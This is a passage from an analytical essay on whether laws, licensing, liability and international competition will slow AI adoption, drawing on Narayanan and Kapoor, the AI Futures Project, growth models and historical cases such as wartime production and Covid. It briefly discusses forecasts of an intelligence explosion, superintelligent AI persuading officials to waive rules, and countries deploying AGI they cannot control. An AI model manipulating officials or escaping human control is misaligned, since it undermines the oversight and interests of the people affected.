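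In 2017 Congress considered two bills to create a national framework for driverless cars, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, either would have preempted some state rules and created a path for the cars into interstate commerce. Neither became law, which shows that a wealthy industry can ask for preemption and not get it. The article blames the bills' failure on bad-faith arguments by opponents. Waymo could expand anyway because its cars kept their steering wheels and pedals and so met existing federal standards. The bills mattered more to companies that wanted to build cars without those controls.

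Liability makes law and technology harder to separate. A driverless car that usually handles snow may still crash often enough to make winter service unprofitable once victims sue. An engineer and the company's lawyer would disagree about whether unreliability or legal risk was to blame. Abolishing liability might bring the cars to colder cities sooner, but it would not make them crash less often.

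Competition between countries hasn't removed these rules either. Chinese companies compete directly with American ones, yet in late 2025 China's regulators approved only two of the nine carmakers that had applied to sell self-driving cars, and allowed those two little more than further testing.

### Professions with something to lose

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss rules that already exist. *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, an online essay written after ChatGPT's release, predicts new ones. The essay argues that ChatGPT lets lawyers, doctors, academics and journalists see at home how AI could replace them. These professionals have far more contact with politicians than truck drivers do, and most legislators, donors and civil servants come from the same class.

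The author expects them to ask for protection but give other reasons for it. A legislature could ban AI from giving medical advice on the grounds that patients can't trust it, restrict image models to protect children, or make developers liable for what their models do. It could also extend occupational licensing, or require AI developers to hold licenses, on terms that suit large companies willing to stay out of certain fields. The author doesn't expect these rules to be well designed, but thinks together they would slow research and deployment.

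Licensing puts the professions in a strong position to resist AI adoption. About one in four American jobs requires a license, according to Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). In the same piece, the legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth argues that licensing boards adapt slowly to technology and so limit the public's access to services. Historically, American states were more likely to regulate an occupation once its members had formed a state association. They also licensed occupations earlier and more often when bad work could harm customers. A licensing rule can protect both a profession's income and its clients' safety, so opponents can't easily dismiss it as self-interest.

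In the comments on the protectionism essay, a reader objected that no coalition would form to stop AI because it stands to benefit nearly everyone, including people whose jobs it threatens. The reader added that fear of China and the political power of large technology companies would also discourage restrictions. The author replied that the protectionist impulse would probably be stronger, and that the two pressures could combine if, for example, large companies took military contracts and tacitly agreed not to sell AI that replaces lawyers.

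Another objection was that slowing AI would take new federal laws, which technology companies could block by winning over just one of the House, the Senate, the presidency, the courts or the bureaucracy. The author answered that agencies could stretch their existing powers, as a federal agency did when it stopped evictions during the Covid pandemic. That approach has limits, since the Supreme Court ended the eviction moratorium in August 2021, after about a year.

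Because a bill can fail at many stages, professions that the law already protects have an advantage. A state medical association that likes the current rules only has to block their repeal. The protectionism argument is therefore a more convincing reason to expect old rules limiting AI use to survive than to expect new rules to slow AI research.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The profession has survived, and Narayanan points to projections that it will grow for decades. He says the projected growth doesn't seem to be due to any identified capability in which radiologists beat AI. Licensing and liability may be part of the reason, but he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

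### If AI does the reorganizing itself

The AI Futures Project answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and then to overcome the obstacles to its own spread. It argues that self-driving cars took decades because today's AI learns inefficiently from data, and that this could change. Human teenagers, by comparison, learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Factories and robots would face more barriers, but AI could help with the engineering and the bureaucracy.

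In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the limits lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its design. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement.

The example of a teenager who learns to drive quickly is a good reply to the claim that learning must be slow, but a weaker reply to the claim that approval must be slow. A state can license a teenager after a short test because one bad driver can cause only a limited number of accidents. A flaw in a fleet's software would affect thousands of cars at once, so a regulator would have reason to demand more evidence however quickly the AI had learned.

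The AI Futures Project also expects AI companies to use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists this prediction among those that have already proved false or soon will. But even if it had held, most rules would still be vulnerable, because waiving them may serve an official's interests. An official who waives a permit, for example, may gain a factory, jobs and a grateful donor.

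### Use that spreads without permission

The AI Futures Project also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, although the most aggressive users set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT on her phone. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

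Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures are weak evidence of what people use AI for. In the guide, they cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The 76% and the 12% come from different surveys with different questions, so neither refutes the other. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot.

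A general chatbot can enter a clinic without the approval that a diagnostic device needs, because the rule covers only products sold for medical use. The doctor still needs a license and remains liable. AI can therefore spread quickly as an adviser to professionals while the law still prevents it from replacing them. Much of the economic effect in AI 2027 depends on AI replacing workers.

### Harm that comes before adoption

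Some effects of AI don't depend on widespread adoption. In AI 2027, AI use by AI companies, politicians and the military matters most, so slow adoption by hospitals would not delay an intelligence explosion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and only weak evidence about the technology they are adopting.

The journalist Derek Thompson raised the case of criminals and terrorists. He accepted that AI would change the labor market slowly, but argued that its dangers could justify "extraordinary" rules to keep companies from selling risky products. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They concede that attackers can skip the slow process of organizational adoption, but their argument about misuse has always rested on the balance between attackers and defenders, not on slow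 adoption.

They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. By this standard, export controls on chips are modest. Requiring a license for every model release would be far more extreme, especially if a president imposed it alone.

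Kapoor and Narayanan think rules meant to keep dangerous AI abilities scarce would be very burdensome and achieve little. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are well known and rivals can catch up within months. A government would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on open models, then on paid access, and perhaps on researchers' travel. They note that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

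They prefer to make society more resilient, for example by having governments pay people to find security flaws, help schools and hospitals test their defenses, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. But they admit that these measures need legislation and funding from Congress and cooperation from many agencies, and that decades of accumulating veto points and procedures have weakened the American government's ability to take them.

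This admission complicates Kapoor and Narayanan's wider view, because the slow institutions that give society time to adapt to AI may also fail to use that time. They expect governments that don't invest in resilience to be forced into more drastic action, and they mention the Defense Production Act as a tempting tool because the executive can invoke it alone. Slow lawmaking could therefore leave old rules on using AI in place and still lead to sudden new rules on building and releasing it.

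### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, authors from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find few. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan, three AI 2027 authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best people, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that the world would not be normal if such a system were developed and deployed within a decade.

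On law, the signatories of the statement published in the magazine Asterisk agree mostly on rules that would keep governments and the public informed. They say governments should require developers of the most advanced AI to be open about their safety measures. They want independent auditors to examine systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal safe harbors for outside safety researchers. They also want governments to hire people who can follow the technology. All of them think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and they want the public to learn quickly about advances and safety incidents. Disclosure rules that covered internal models would have closed the gap that keeps the British government uninformed in AI 2027.

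They also agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making. AI 2027 allows for handing over important responsibilities later, after rigorous proof that the systems are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep controlling AI, and think this will make up much of future human work.

The statement doesn't mention drug approval, professional licensing, building permits or special economic zones. The signatories agree that wider use of AI is generally good and that governments can encourage it, but they don't discuss which existing rules should be relaxed or removed. Whether legislatures could decide this in time depends partly on when strong AGI arrives. The three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, which would leave two to five congressional elections after the statement appeared.

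The two camps disagree more about new restrictions on building AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most policies that try to limit who can have powerful AI, including development licenses and bans on open models, because they think such policies would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. The AI Futures Project, which expects existing rules to give way most easily, asks for the strictest new ones. Its Plan A depends on licenses and a capability limit.

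## Arguments and models on whether competition forces rules to fall

In AI 2027, the US and China waive rules in special economic zones because each fears the other's robots. A more general argument predicts the same result without an arms buildup or a superintelligent lobbyist. It has four steps:

1. Some jurisdiction lets AI and robots do most of the work that people do now.
2. Its economy then grows much faster than stricter ones.
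3. Other governments notice this and blame their own rules.
4. They relax the rules, or the permissive jurisdiction overtakes them in wealth and military power.

If every step of this argument holds, most of the world's production ends up under permissive rules, whatever strict governments choose. A strict country could still keep its rules, grow at its usual pace and import cheap goods from robot factories abroad. Its citizens would be richer than before, though much poorer than people in permissive countries. The pressure to loosen rules therefore comes mainly from fear of relative decline, and it should be strongest on countries with powerful rivals.

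### A permissive area that outgrows the world

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how quickly a permissive economy could overtake the rest. Suppose an area starts with 5% of world output and grows 30% a year, while everyone else grows 3%. Its share after t years is

5 × 1.3^t ÷ (5 × 1.3^t + 95 × 1.03^t).

This gives the area about 35% of world output after ten years and 85% after twenty, with its share passing half in the thirteenth year. Its starting size matters less than its growth rate. An area that began with 1% would still have just over half after twenty years, whereas one that began with 5% and grew 10% a year would have about 16%.

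The illustration assumes that looser rules cause the fast growth and that the gap lasts for decades. Neither is certain, and estimates of how much AI could add to growth vary enormously. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) saw no sign of agreement between economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years, and others who think growth above 30% a year is plausible.

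### What one growth model implies about regulation

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against explosive growth, defined as gross world product, the total output of all countries, rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a year. Growth in the illustration above never quite reaches that threshold, because the strict countries hold down the average. After ten years, the world economy would be growing by about 12% a year.

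Their case for explosive growth starts from the fact that an economy can invest in more machines but can't quickly produce more people. If AI could replace workers, investment would increase the supply of labor as well as machines. In a simple model with no technological progress, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate that the computing equivalent of one worker costs about $15,000, so the condition holds if s is at least 20%, which is historically normal in Western countries.

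The $15,000 figure depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a human brain does, and it excludes the cost of a robot body. If the brain does ten times as much computation as estimated, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 chip prices, though chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years.

Law doesn't appear in this model, so Erdil and Besiroglu discuss it as the first of nine objections. A government could restrict large training runs, ban AI from some work (such as treating patients without human supervision) or interpret intellectual property law so strictly that developers run short of data. They doubt that governments could enforce such rules for decades across a large enough part of the world. Better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of training, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance. The human brain shows that human-level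 ability can require little energy or data. If AI became equally efficient, policing it would be like tracking every child born anywhere.

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Governments cooperate on arms control, but imperfectly, and nuclear weapons have still spread. They think AI creates similar incentives because it could bring a military advantage as well as great wealth.

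In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments", Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu conclude that regulation is "unlikely" (10% to 33% on their scale) to block explosive growth. They rate explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%) if AI that can do nearly all work arrives. These ranges are their judgments, not results of the growth model. They also admit that they don't know how often governments have blocked, for many decades, innovations that could have multiplied a leading economy's output by ten, and few such innovations have ever existed.

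Their point about cheap training applies mainly to rules on building AI. In a debate published a few months before the review, Besiroglu estimated that training costs fall by roughly 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and a cap on training would be very hard to enforce. But a hobbyist who trained an excellent medical model still couldn't legally prescribe drugs with it or sell it to a hospital. Hospitals are few, visible and easy to sue, so rules on use don't become harder to enforce nearly as quickly.

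Both men have since gained a commercial interest in the question. *AGI is still 30 years away*, their interview with Dwarkesh, introduces them as founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. They now expect AGI in 2045 or later and doubt an intelligence explosion is plausible, but they still expect explosive growth.

### Explosive growth with many rules intact

Regulation could fail to block explosive growth even if most rules on using AI survived. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for what happens when machines make most tasks almost free and people still have to do the rest. Output rises by a factor of

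f^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ),

where f is the fraction of tasks left to people and ρ is a negative number that measures how poorly other things substitute for those tasks. The further ρ is below zero, the worse the substitutes. Suppose the law reserves a quarter of all tasks for people. With ρ at −1, output still rises 16-fold. With ρ at −2, which they consider pessimistic, it rises 8-fold.

The economy's growth rate then depends on how long the change takes. A 16-fold increase over ten years is about 32% a year, but over thirty years it is less than 10% a year. So doctors, lawyers and teachers could keep their legal protection through explosive economic growth, as long as automation elsewhere was quick.

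The formula treats all tasks alike, which is a serious simplification when the obstacle is a law. A ban on AI surgeons wouldn't stop robots from building more robots, but a rule that a human inspector must approve every new power plant could delay everything that needs electricity. Competition would create much more pressure to remove the inspection rule, although the surgeon ban might look more important in a count of tasks reserved for humans.

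### A billion little bottlenecks

Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, expects many small obstacles to add up. He debated explosive growth with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection* (Asterisk, June 2023). They used a stricter definition of at least ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade. Clancy gave this a 10% to 20% chance, assuming that AI can do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu started at 65% on the same assumption and ended by calling anything from 25% to 75% reasonable. Neither gave a separate probability for regulation.

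Clancy models invention as a set of many tasks, all of them necessary. If machines do half of the tasks instantly, the other half take as long as before. Progress can double if the displaced workers retrain for the remaining tasks, but it doesn't explode unless automation speeds up greatly or covers everything. This fits the past century, in which machines took over one job after another while American growth per person stayed at about 2% a year.

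Many of the slow tasks on Clancy's list are legal requirements. Car makers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission and environmental assessments, drug companies need clinical trials, and plumbers and cosmetologists need licenses. He expects governments to update such rules eventually, but through slow and messy democratic procedures. By then, he suggests, the best-protected industries could make up a large share of the economy, because everything else will have become cheap. The public would then have more to gain from opening those industries to AI, but the people who work in them would also have more income to defend.

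Drug development illustrates the problem, again with invented numbers. Suppose a product needs four years of research and then eight years of required trials, twelve in all. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the total falls only to 8.4 years. If the trials also take half as long, it falls to 4.4 years. Trials take up two-thirds of the time at first and 95% once research speeds up, so faster research makes the rule on trials a much bigger obstacle. Pressure to change it would grow even in a country with no foreign rivals.

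But trials also produce knowledge, so the eight years aren't all legal delay. Suppose doctors spend five of them treating and observing patients, and the company spends the other three waiting for approvals. Abolishing the approvals would then cut the total to 5.4 years. Any further reduction would require a better way to learn whether the drug works, or a willingness to sell it with less evidence.

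Besiroglu thinks AI could improve drug testing by designing more informative experiments, running many at once and predicting which drugs are toxic. Running trials in parallel would help a company find the best of a hundred candidates, but it wouldn't help much with learning whether patients survive five years after treatment. Clancy finds Besiroglu's ideas speculative, though he doesn't rule them out.

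Besiroglu accepts that regulation will probably keep AI out of some services, including law and medicine, and that it has arguably slowed nuclear energy. But he doubts that this precedent is a good guide to AI, which could increase output by orders of magnitude and so create far stronger incentives to remove or bypass rules. Clancy replies that this assumes AI will be that powerful. If data, materials or slow experiments hold AI back, the gains will be smaller and so will the political pressure to change the rules.

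The main weakness of the competition argument is that governments are supposed to relax their rules in response to growth that may depend on their having already relaxed them. One permissive jurisdiction could get around this problem by showing the others what automation can do, but only if it can grow quickly while the rest of the world stays strict.

### The industrial explosion

An economy growing 30% a year has to build things, so rules on land, factories and power would matter a great deal. Forethought, a research organization, uses the term "industrial explosion" for a period in which robots and automated factories make more robots and factories. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses standard data on American industry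 to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect an industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to proceed more slowly. In their first stage, AI directs human workers. Fully autonomous robot factories follow, and then nanotechnology. The first stage would happen in ordinary workplaces, which limits what special zones could achieve, as Alexander also concedes. A government that wanted an early lead would have to relax labor law and building codes in those workplaces.

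Forethought's paper suggests that the industrial explosion is likely to favor countries that save more and are more willing to ignore environmental rules, and that authoritarian countries could have both advantages. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such countries could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. If so, a democracy that won the race to AGI could face its strongest pressure to deregulate afterward.

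*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways rules could weaken. Countries with fewer scruples could grow faster and account for more of the world, or more careful countries could lower their own standards to keep up. The first takes many years, as the calculation with the 5% area illustrates. The second could begin as soon as officials believed a rival was about to pull ahead, before anyone had measured extra growth.

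The paper gives no probability that rules will fall, and it also considers that groups with something to lose could persuade governments to adopt regulations that prevent most of the new wealth. It notes that slow drug trials need not prevent a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, because mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly enough to make up for slow progress in medicine. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, a strict rule could last in one field while the rest of the economy changed completely.

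### Common rules and cut-off supplies

Governments could escape the competition by adopting the same rules, as the US and China do in Plan A. If no country permits full automation, none will grow 30% a year and force the others to catch up. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could prevent explosive growth but doubt that it would last, since every member would have a strong reason to leave. The agreement would also have to include nearly every country, because in the 20-year calculation a holdout that starts with 1% of world output ends up with half of it.

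That calculation assumes the holdout can buy whatever it needs. A small country that allowed robot factories would still have to import most of its advanced chips, industrial machinery and AI models. If strict countries refused to sell them, it might grow 10% a year or less, and its example would put little pressure on other countries. So a few countries that control the important supplies could protect their rules without persuading the whole world to adopt them.

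Governments already restrict such exports for other reasons. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht expects tighter limits on chips and model weights as countries try to protect their lead. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release. A country with very permissive laws on using AI can therefore still have no legal way to obtain the best systems.

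Export controls can also fail. Erdil and Besiroglu cite England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints, and England eventually repealed the bans. Model weights are easier to smuggle because they are only a file, but advanced chip technology is harder, because a blueprint is of little use without a chip factory and its specialized equipment.

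Controls would be much less effective if the permissive jurisdiction were the US or China. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output. If its economy grew 30% a year and the rest of the world's grew 3%, its share would reach about 77% after ten years, and it could make much of its own equipment. The competition argument is therefore more convincing when a great power deregulates than when a small country does.

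### Elections and people who say no

The benefits of deregulation could also come too late to help the politicians responsible for it. In the first illustration, the permissive area has only about 12% of world output after four years. Its own economy would have nearly tripled by then, so its citizens would notice the gains sooner, but this assumes full-speed growth from the first day. In practice, layoffs and construction would come before most of the new income, and a president who waived the rules could be campaigning for reelection before many of the factories had opened.

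Leicht warns that the American technology industry's alliance with one party makes AI policy vulnerable to the next change of government. A new majority could cancel executive orders and pass much stricter laws. That possibility alone would make a waiver less effective, because an investor who expects the old rules to return in three years has less reason to build a factory that takes ten years to pay for itself. Authoritarian governments don't face this problem, although they may fear unrest among the unemployed.

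Voters and organized workers can also refuse change even when the benefits are clear. Leicht's example is port automation in the US, which seemed politically feasible for a couple of months until the dockworkers' union stopped it. The union succeeded despite the expected economic gains and even though America's rivals had already automated their ports. He expects AI to threaten a richer, larger and more visible group, which includes many young professionals and should be harder to defeat than the dockworkers.

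The case shows that foreign competition doesn't always overcome local resistance, but automated ports would add very little to national income, so a government could give in to the union at low cost. Giving in to every threatened profession would be far more expensive if it meant the economy grew 3% a year instead of 30%. With gains that large, a government could also pay the losers generously. Leicht thinks advocates of automation will have to offer the losers something much more definite than a promise that society as a whole will benefit.

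Besiroglu raises a grimmer possibility in the debate with Clancy. If AI does most work, strikes would have little force, and AI could help governments suppress protests. The people who profit from growth might then write the rules. But workers would lose this leverage only after extensive automation. They would have the most leverage early on, when the benefits of deregulation were still small and uncertain, and laws they won then could slow the growth that would otherwise weaken them.

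An accident could also turn the public against AI. Leicht notes that nuclear power stalled in the US after Three Mile Island and that the Soviet Union grew wary of it after Chernobyl, even though the two countries were rivals.

### Whether deregulating to win defeats itself

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that governments are already removing rules under pressure to win the AI race, and that they are making a mistake. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". It rests on the belief that every month gained in the race does more for national security than any safety that oversight could provide. Abiri accepts national security as the goal but argues that the policy fails to achieve it.

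The policy is based on the assumption that deregulation produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast for that, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that gives up safeguards to get ahead may lose its lead within a year and still lack the safeguards.

Supporters of the competition argument also assume that rules slow innovation a great deal. Abiri argues that clear rules often help, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the same of electronic signatures and small drones. Much of the research Abiri relies on is about environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, which gives too little weight to subsidies and cheaper batteries. Small average effects in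 ordinary industries are also weak evidence about a rule that keeps humans in every job. But if he is right about most rules, a country that dropped them wouldn't grow much faster, and the competition argument fails at its second step.

Finally, Abiri expects deregulation to make all the countries that adopt it less safe, even though each does so on the assumption that getting ahead will protect it. Weaker oversight would first help hostile governments with cyberattacks and propaganda, later make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually lead countries to deploy AGI that they can't control.

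The strongest reply is that one country can't end the race through its own restraint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports required safety tests before release but says such rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they could favor the countries that ignore them. If China dropped its tests regardless of what the US did, American tests would cost the US time, and the world would still face an untested Chinese system. Abiri uses the rapid spread of AI to argue against the idea of a lasting lead, but that spread also makes it harder for one country to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation by holding back.

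An industrial explosion would strengthen this reply, because a rival that can copy software or steal a model can't copy a million robots and the power plants that run them. Forethought's paper adds that if growth keeps accelerating, a small head start becomes a larger proportional lead, even when both countries follow the same path. Abiri's evidence of a shrinking gap is about AI models, so it doesn't show whether a lead in physical production would last.

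The reply is strong against a one-sided cap on capability, which Plan A avoids by binding both countries. It is weaker against rules that protect people at home. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to carry out an attack with materials from domestic suppliers, whatever China does, and product approval protects the country's own patients. A government could keep both rules while racing and would probably lose little speed.

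A person can accept the forecast that race pressure will remove rules without accepting the advice that it should, or the reverse. Abiri accepts much of the forecast but rejects the advice. Erdil and Besiroglu expect that regulation will not stop explosive growth, but they allow that it may be prudent. Forethought's paper treats a race to the bottom as a danger but also recommends waiving or revising some rules now, such as those that keep civil servants from using the best AI models in sensitive work.

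The forecast supports the advice only if a government can show that keeping a particular rule would cost more than what the rule protects is worth. A growth model can help estimate the cost by calculating how much output the rule prevents. It can't put a value on the accidents avoided, and gross world product leaves out most of what people would lose in an accident.

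## What happened to legal barriers in past wars, crises and technology races

History offers some evidence of whether a frightened government would drop a rule, which growth models can't show. Since anyone can find a case to fit almost any view, the six below follow a rule of selection. Three are cases that the scenarios cite. AI 2027 models its robot economy on wartime industry, and Aschenbrenner compares his project to the atomic bomb program and the response to Covid. The other three are American disputes of the 1970s that are evidence against the scenarios. Congress, not the president, cleared the way for the Alaska pipeline, while rules on supersonic aircraft and nuclear plants got stricter despite foreign rivals or fuel shortages.

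### War production, 1941–45

Before World War II, the US government usually had to advertise for bids when it bought ships or weapons. Inspectors checked merchant ships, a federal commission licensed trucking companies, and antitrust law kept competitors from dividing up work. These rules could slow a sudden buildup. Congress began to loosen them while the country was still at peace, under the national emergency President Roosevelt declared in September 1939. It loosened them much further after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

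Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the First War Powers Act let the president exempt war contracts from ordinary contracting law. The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 required the agencies that inspected ships to waive the inspection laws whenever the secretary of war or navy asked (U.S. Congress, 1942). It also let the trucking commission waive any permit or rule it had issued, and let the navy buy ships, aircraft and machine tools without bids. Under the act, agencies could occupy land they needed as soon as they filed their case in court, before the price was settled.

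This is close to what AI 2027 means by waiving red tape, but Congress attached conditions. The navy had to report its no-bid contracts every three months, and a contractor's fixed fee couldn't exceed 7% of the estimated cost. Owners of seized property still got the fair compensation required by the Constitution. When the trucking commission told companies how to use their trucks, it had to respect state limits on size and weight. Overtime pay also stayed in force, although some employers wanted Congress to suspend it for the war.

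Antitrust law also stayed on the books. In March 1942 the Justice Department agreed to postpone lawsuits that would interfere with war production, and in June Congress let the head of the War Production Board shield particular joint actions by companies from antitrust law. But in October Congress suspended the time limit for antitrust cases so that prosecutors could bring them after the war.

For civilian businesses, the war brought far more rules than it removed. The government stopped passenger car production in February 1942 and most nonessential construction in April, and it froze most retail prices that spring. The U.S. Congress let the president allocate any scarce material or facility as he thought necessary, in wording much like that of today's Defense Production Act. People who defied an order faced up to a year in prison. A company that broke a private contract by obeying an order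 was not liable to its customer.

The Second War Powers Act let any agency obtain the Commerce Department's records for the war, including census returns, even if other laws made them confidential. Historians later found that in 1943 the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Congress repealed the provision in 1947, according to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Second War Powers Act*.

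Most of the Second War Powers Act was due to expire at the end of 1944, when the old laws would return "as though this Act had not been enacted". Congress extended the Act because the war was still going on. The First War Powers Act was to run until six months after the war, according to the U.S. Code's *Second War Powers Act, 1942* (2001). In early 1947 Congress called for the office that ran the remaining controls to close by June 30, and an executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code arranged this. The waivers lasted about five years, but Congress revived the power to allocate materials in 1950, when the Korean War began.

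American factories made about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944. Waivers explain only part of this increase, because the government also paid for many of the factories and guaranteed the orders. Even with this help, production took time to grow. Ford began building its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in spring 1941, but the plant didn't reach its peak of about one bomber an hour until 1944. Ford had to design tools, train workers and find them housing. The wartime record can't confirm AI 2027's assumption that superintelligent managers would do such work about five times as fast. It does suggest that governments at war will waive many legal requirements for factories, and that the factories will still take time to reach full production.

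### The bomb and the atomic monopoly

The Manhattan Project faced few legal barriers. In December 1942, its physicists started the world's first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. They needed no license because no law covered reactors, and the laboratory's director didn't ask the university's president for permission. A company that trains a dangerous model in its own data center today also faces few legal barriers.

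In February 1943 a federal judge used the Second War Powers Act to give the army possession of the first farmland at Hanford, Washington, where the Manhattan Project built reactors to make plutonium. Owners could contest the price but had to leave. The army spent about $2 billion on the project in all. Congress had agreed to pay for the war in general, but it never debated the bomb, and only a few legislators knew what the money was for.

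A project started under the pressure of a race can continue after the race has ended. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist who left for that reason.

The major legal change came after the war, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a new barrier. The Act reserved ownership of fissionable material, and of the plants that made it, for the federal government. It also made information about nuclear weapons secret by default and stopped the US from sharing it even with Britain, its wartime partner. An American electricity company couldn't own a reactor, however safe its design. This supports reading The Project as a scenario in which state control keeps civilian users out, at least for a while.

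That government monopoly lasted eight years. By then the Soviet Union had its own bomb, so secrecy had failed to preserve the American lead. The Soviet Union and Britain were also developing nuclear power, and American companies wanted to do the same. In 1954 Congress let private companies own and operate reactors with a federal license, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

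The statute that legalized nuclear power was not enough on its own. Private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, and companies feared that an accident could cost far more. In 1957 Congress passed a second statute, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's total liability for an accident at the combined amount of private and government cover.

### Covid in 2020

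The slow-diffusion accounts predict that law will matter most in medicine, and governments loosened some medical rules within weeks during Covid. Before 2020, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, generally paid for a video appointment only if the patient lived in a rural area and went to a clinic to take the call. Doctors usually needed a license in the patient's state. Privacy law also discouraged them from using ordinary video apps.

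On March 6, 2020, Congress gave the health secretary power to waive Medicare's limits on remote visits, and he used it that month. His department also announced that it wouldn't penalize doctors for using everyday apps in good faith. Nearly every state relaxed its licensing rules in some way. Medicare patients had about 840,000 remote visits in 2019 and nearly 53 million in 2020. The technology had existed for years, so law and payment rules had evidently been limiting its use.

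However, the waivers let doctors who were already licensed work across state lines or over video. No state let unlicensed people or software treat patients alone. The waivers are therefore weaker evidence that governments will let AI replace professionals than that they will let professionals use it more freely.

The emergency also created a barrier. Hospital laboratories normally develop many of their own tests without approval from the Food and Drug Administration. When the health secretary declared an emergency on February 4, the agency began requiring special authorization for the laboratories' coronavirus tests. It eased the requirement on February 29, after the virus had been spreading for weeks.

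COVID-19 vaccines are the clearest case of a rule that held. The FDA could authorize a vaccine for emergency use without full approval, but it still demanded a large trial. It asked for at least 50% effectiveness and about two months of safety data after the final dose. The safety requirement made a vaccine before the November 2020 election unlikely. The White House resisted it, but the FDA published it anyway. Russia added race pressure that August by approving Sputnik V after testing it on only 76 people. The US didn't follow, and nine vaccine makers publicly promised to wait for results from large trials. They needed people to trust the product, so a weaker rule would have gained them little.

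Pfizer's trial began in late July and eventually enrolled about 44,000 participants, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11. This was much faster than usual, partly because companies ran stages of testing in parallel and the government bought doses before anyone knew whether they worked. The trial also went faster because the virus was widespread. The main result rested on 170 infections, 162 of them among the roughly half of participants who had received a placebo. If the virus had been a tenth as common, Pfizer would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long to see the same number of cases, even if regulators had waived their rules.

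The FDA did lower its standard for another product. In March it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, for some Covid patients. It withdrew the authorization in June, when better evidence showed no benefit.

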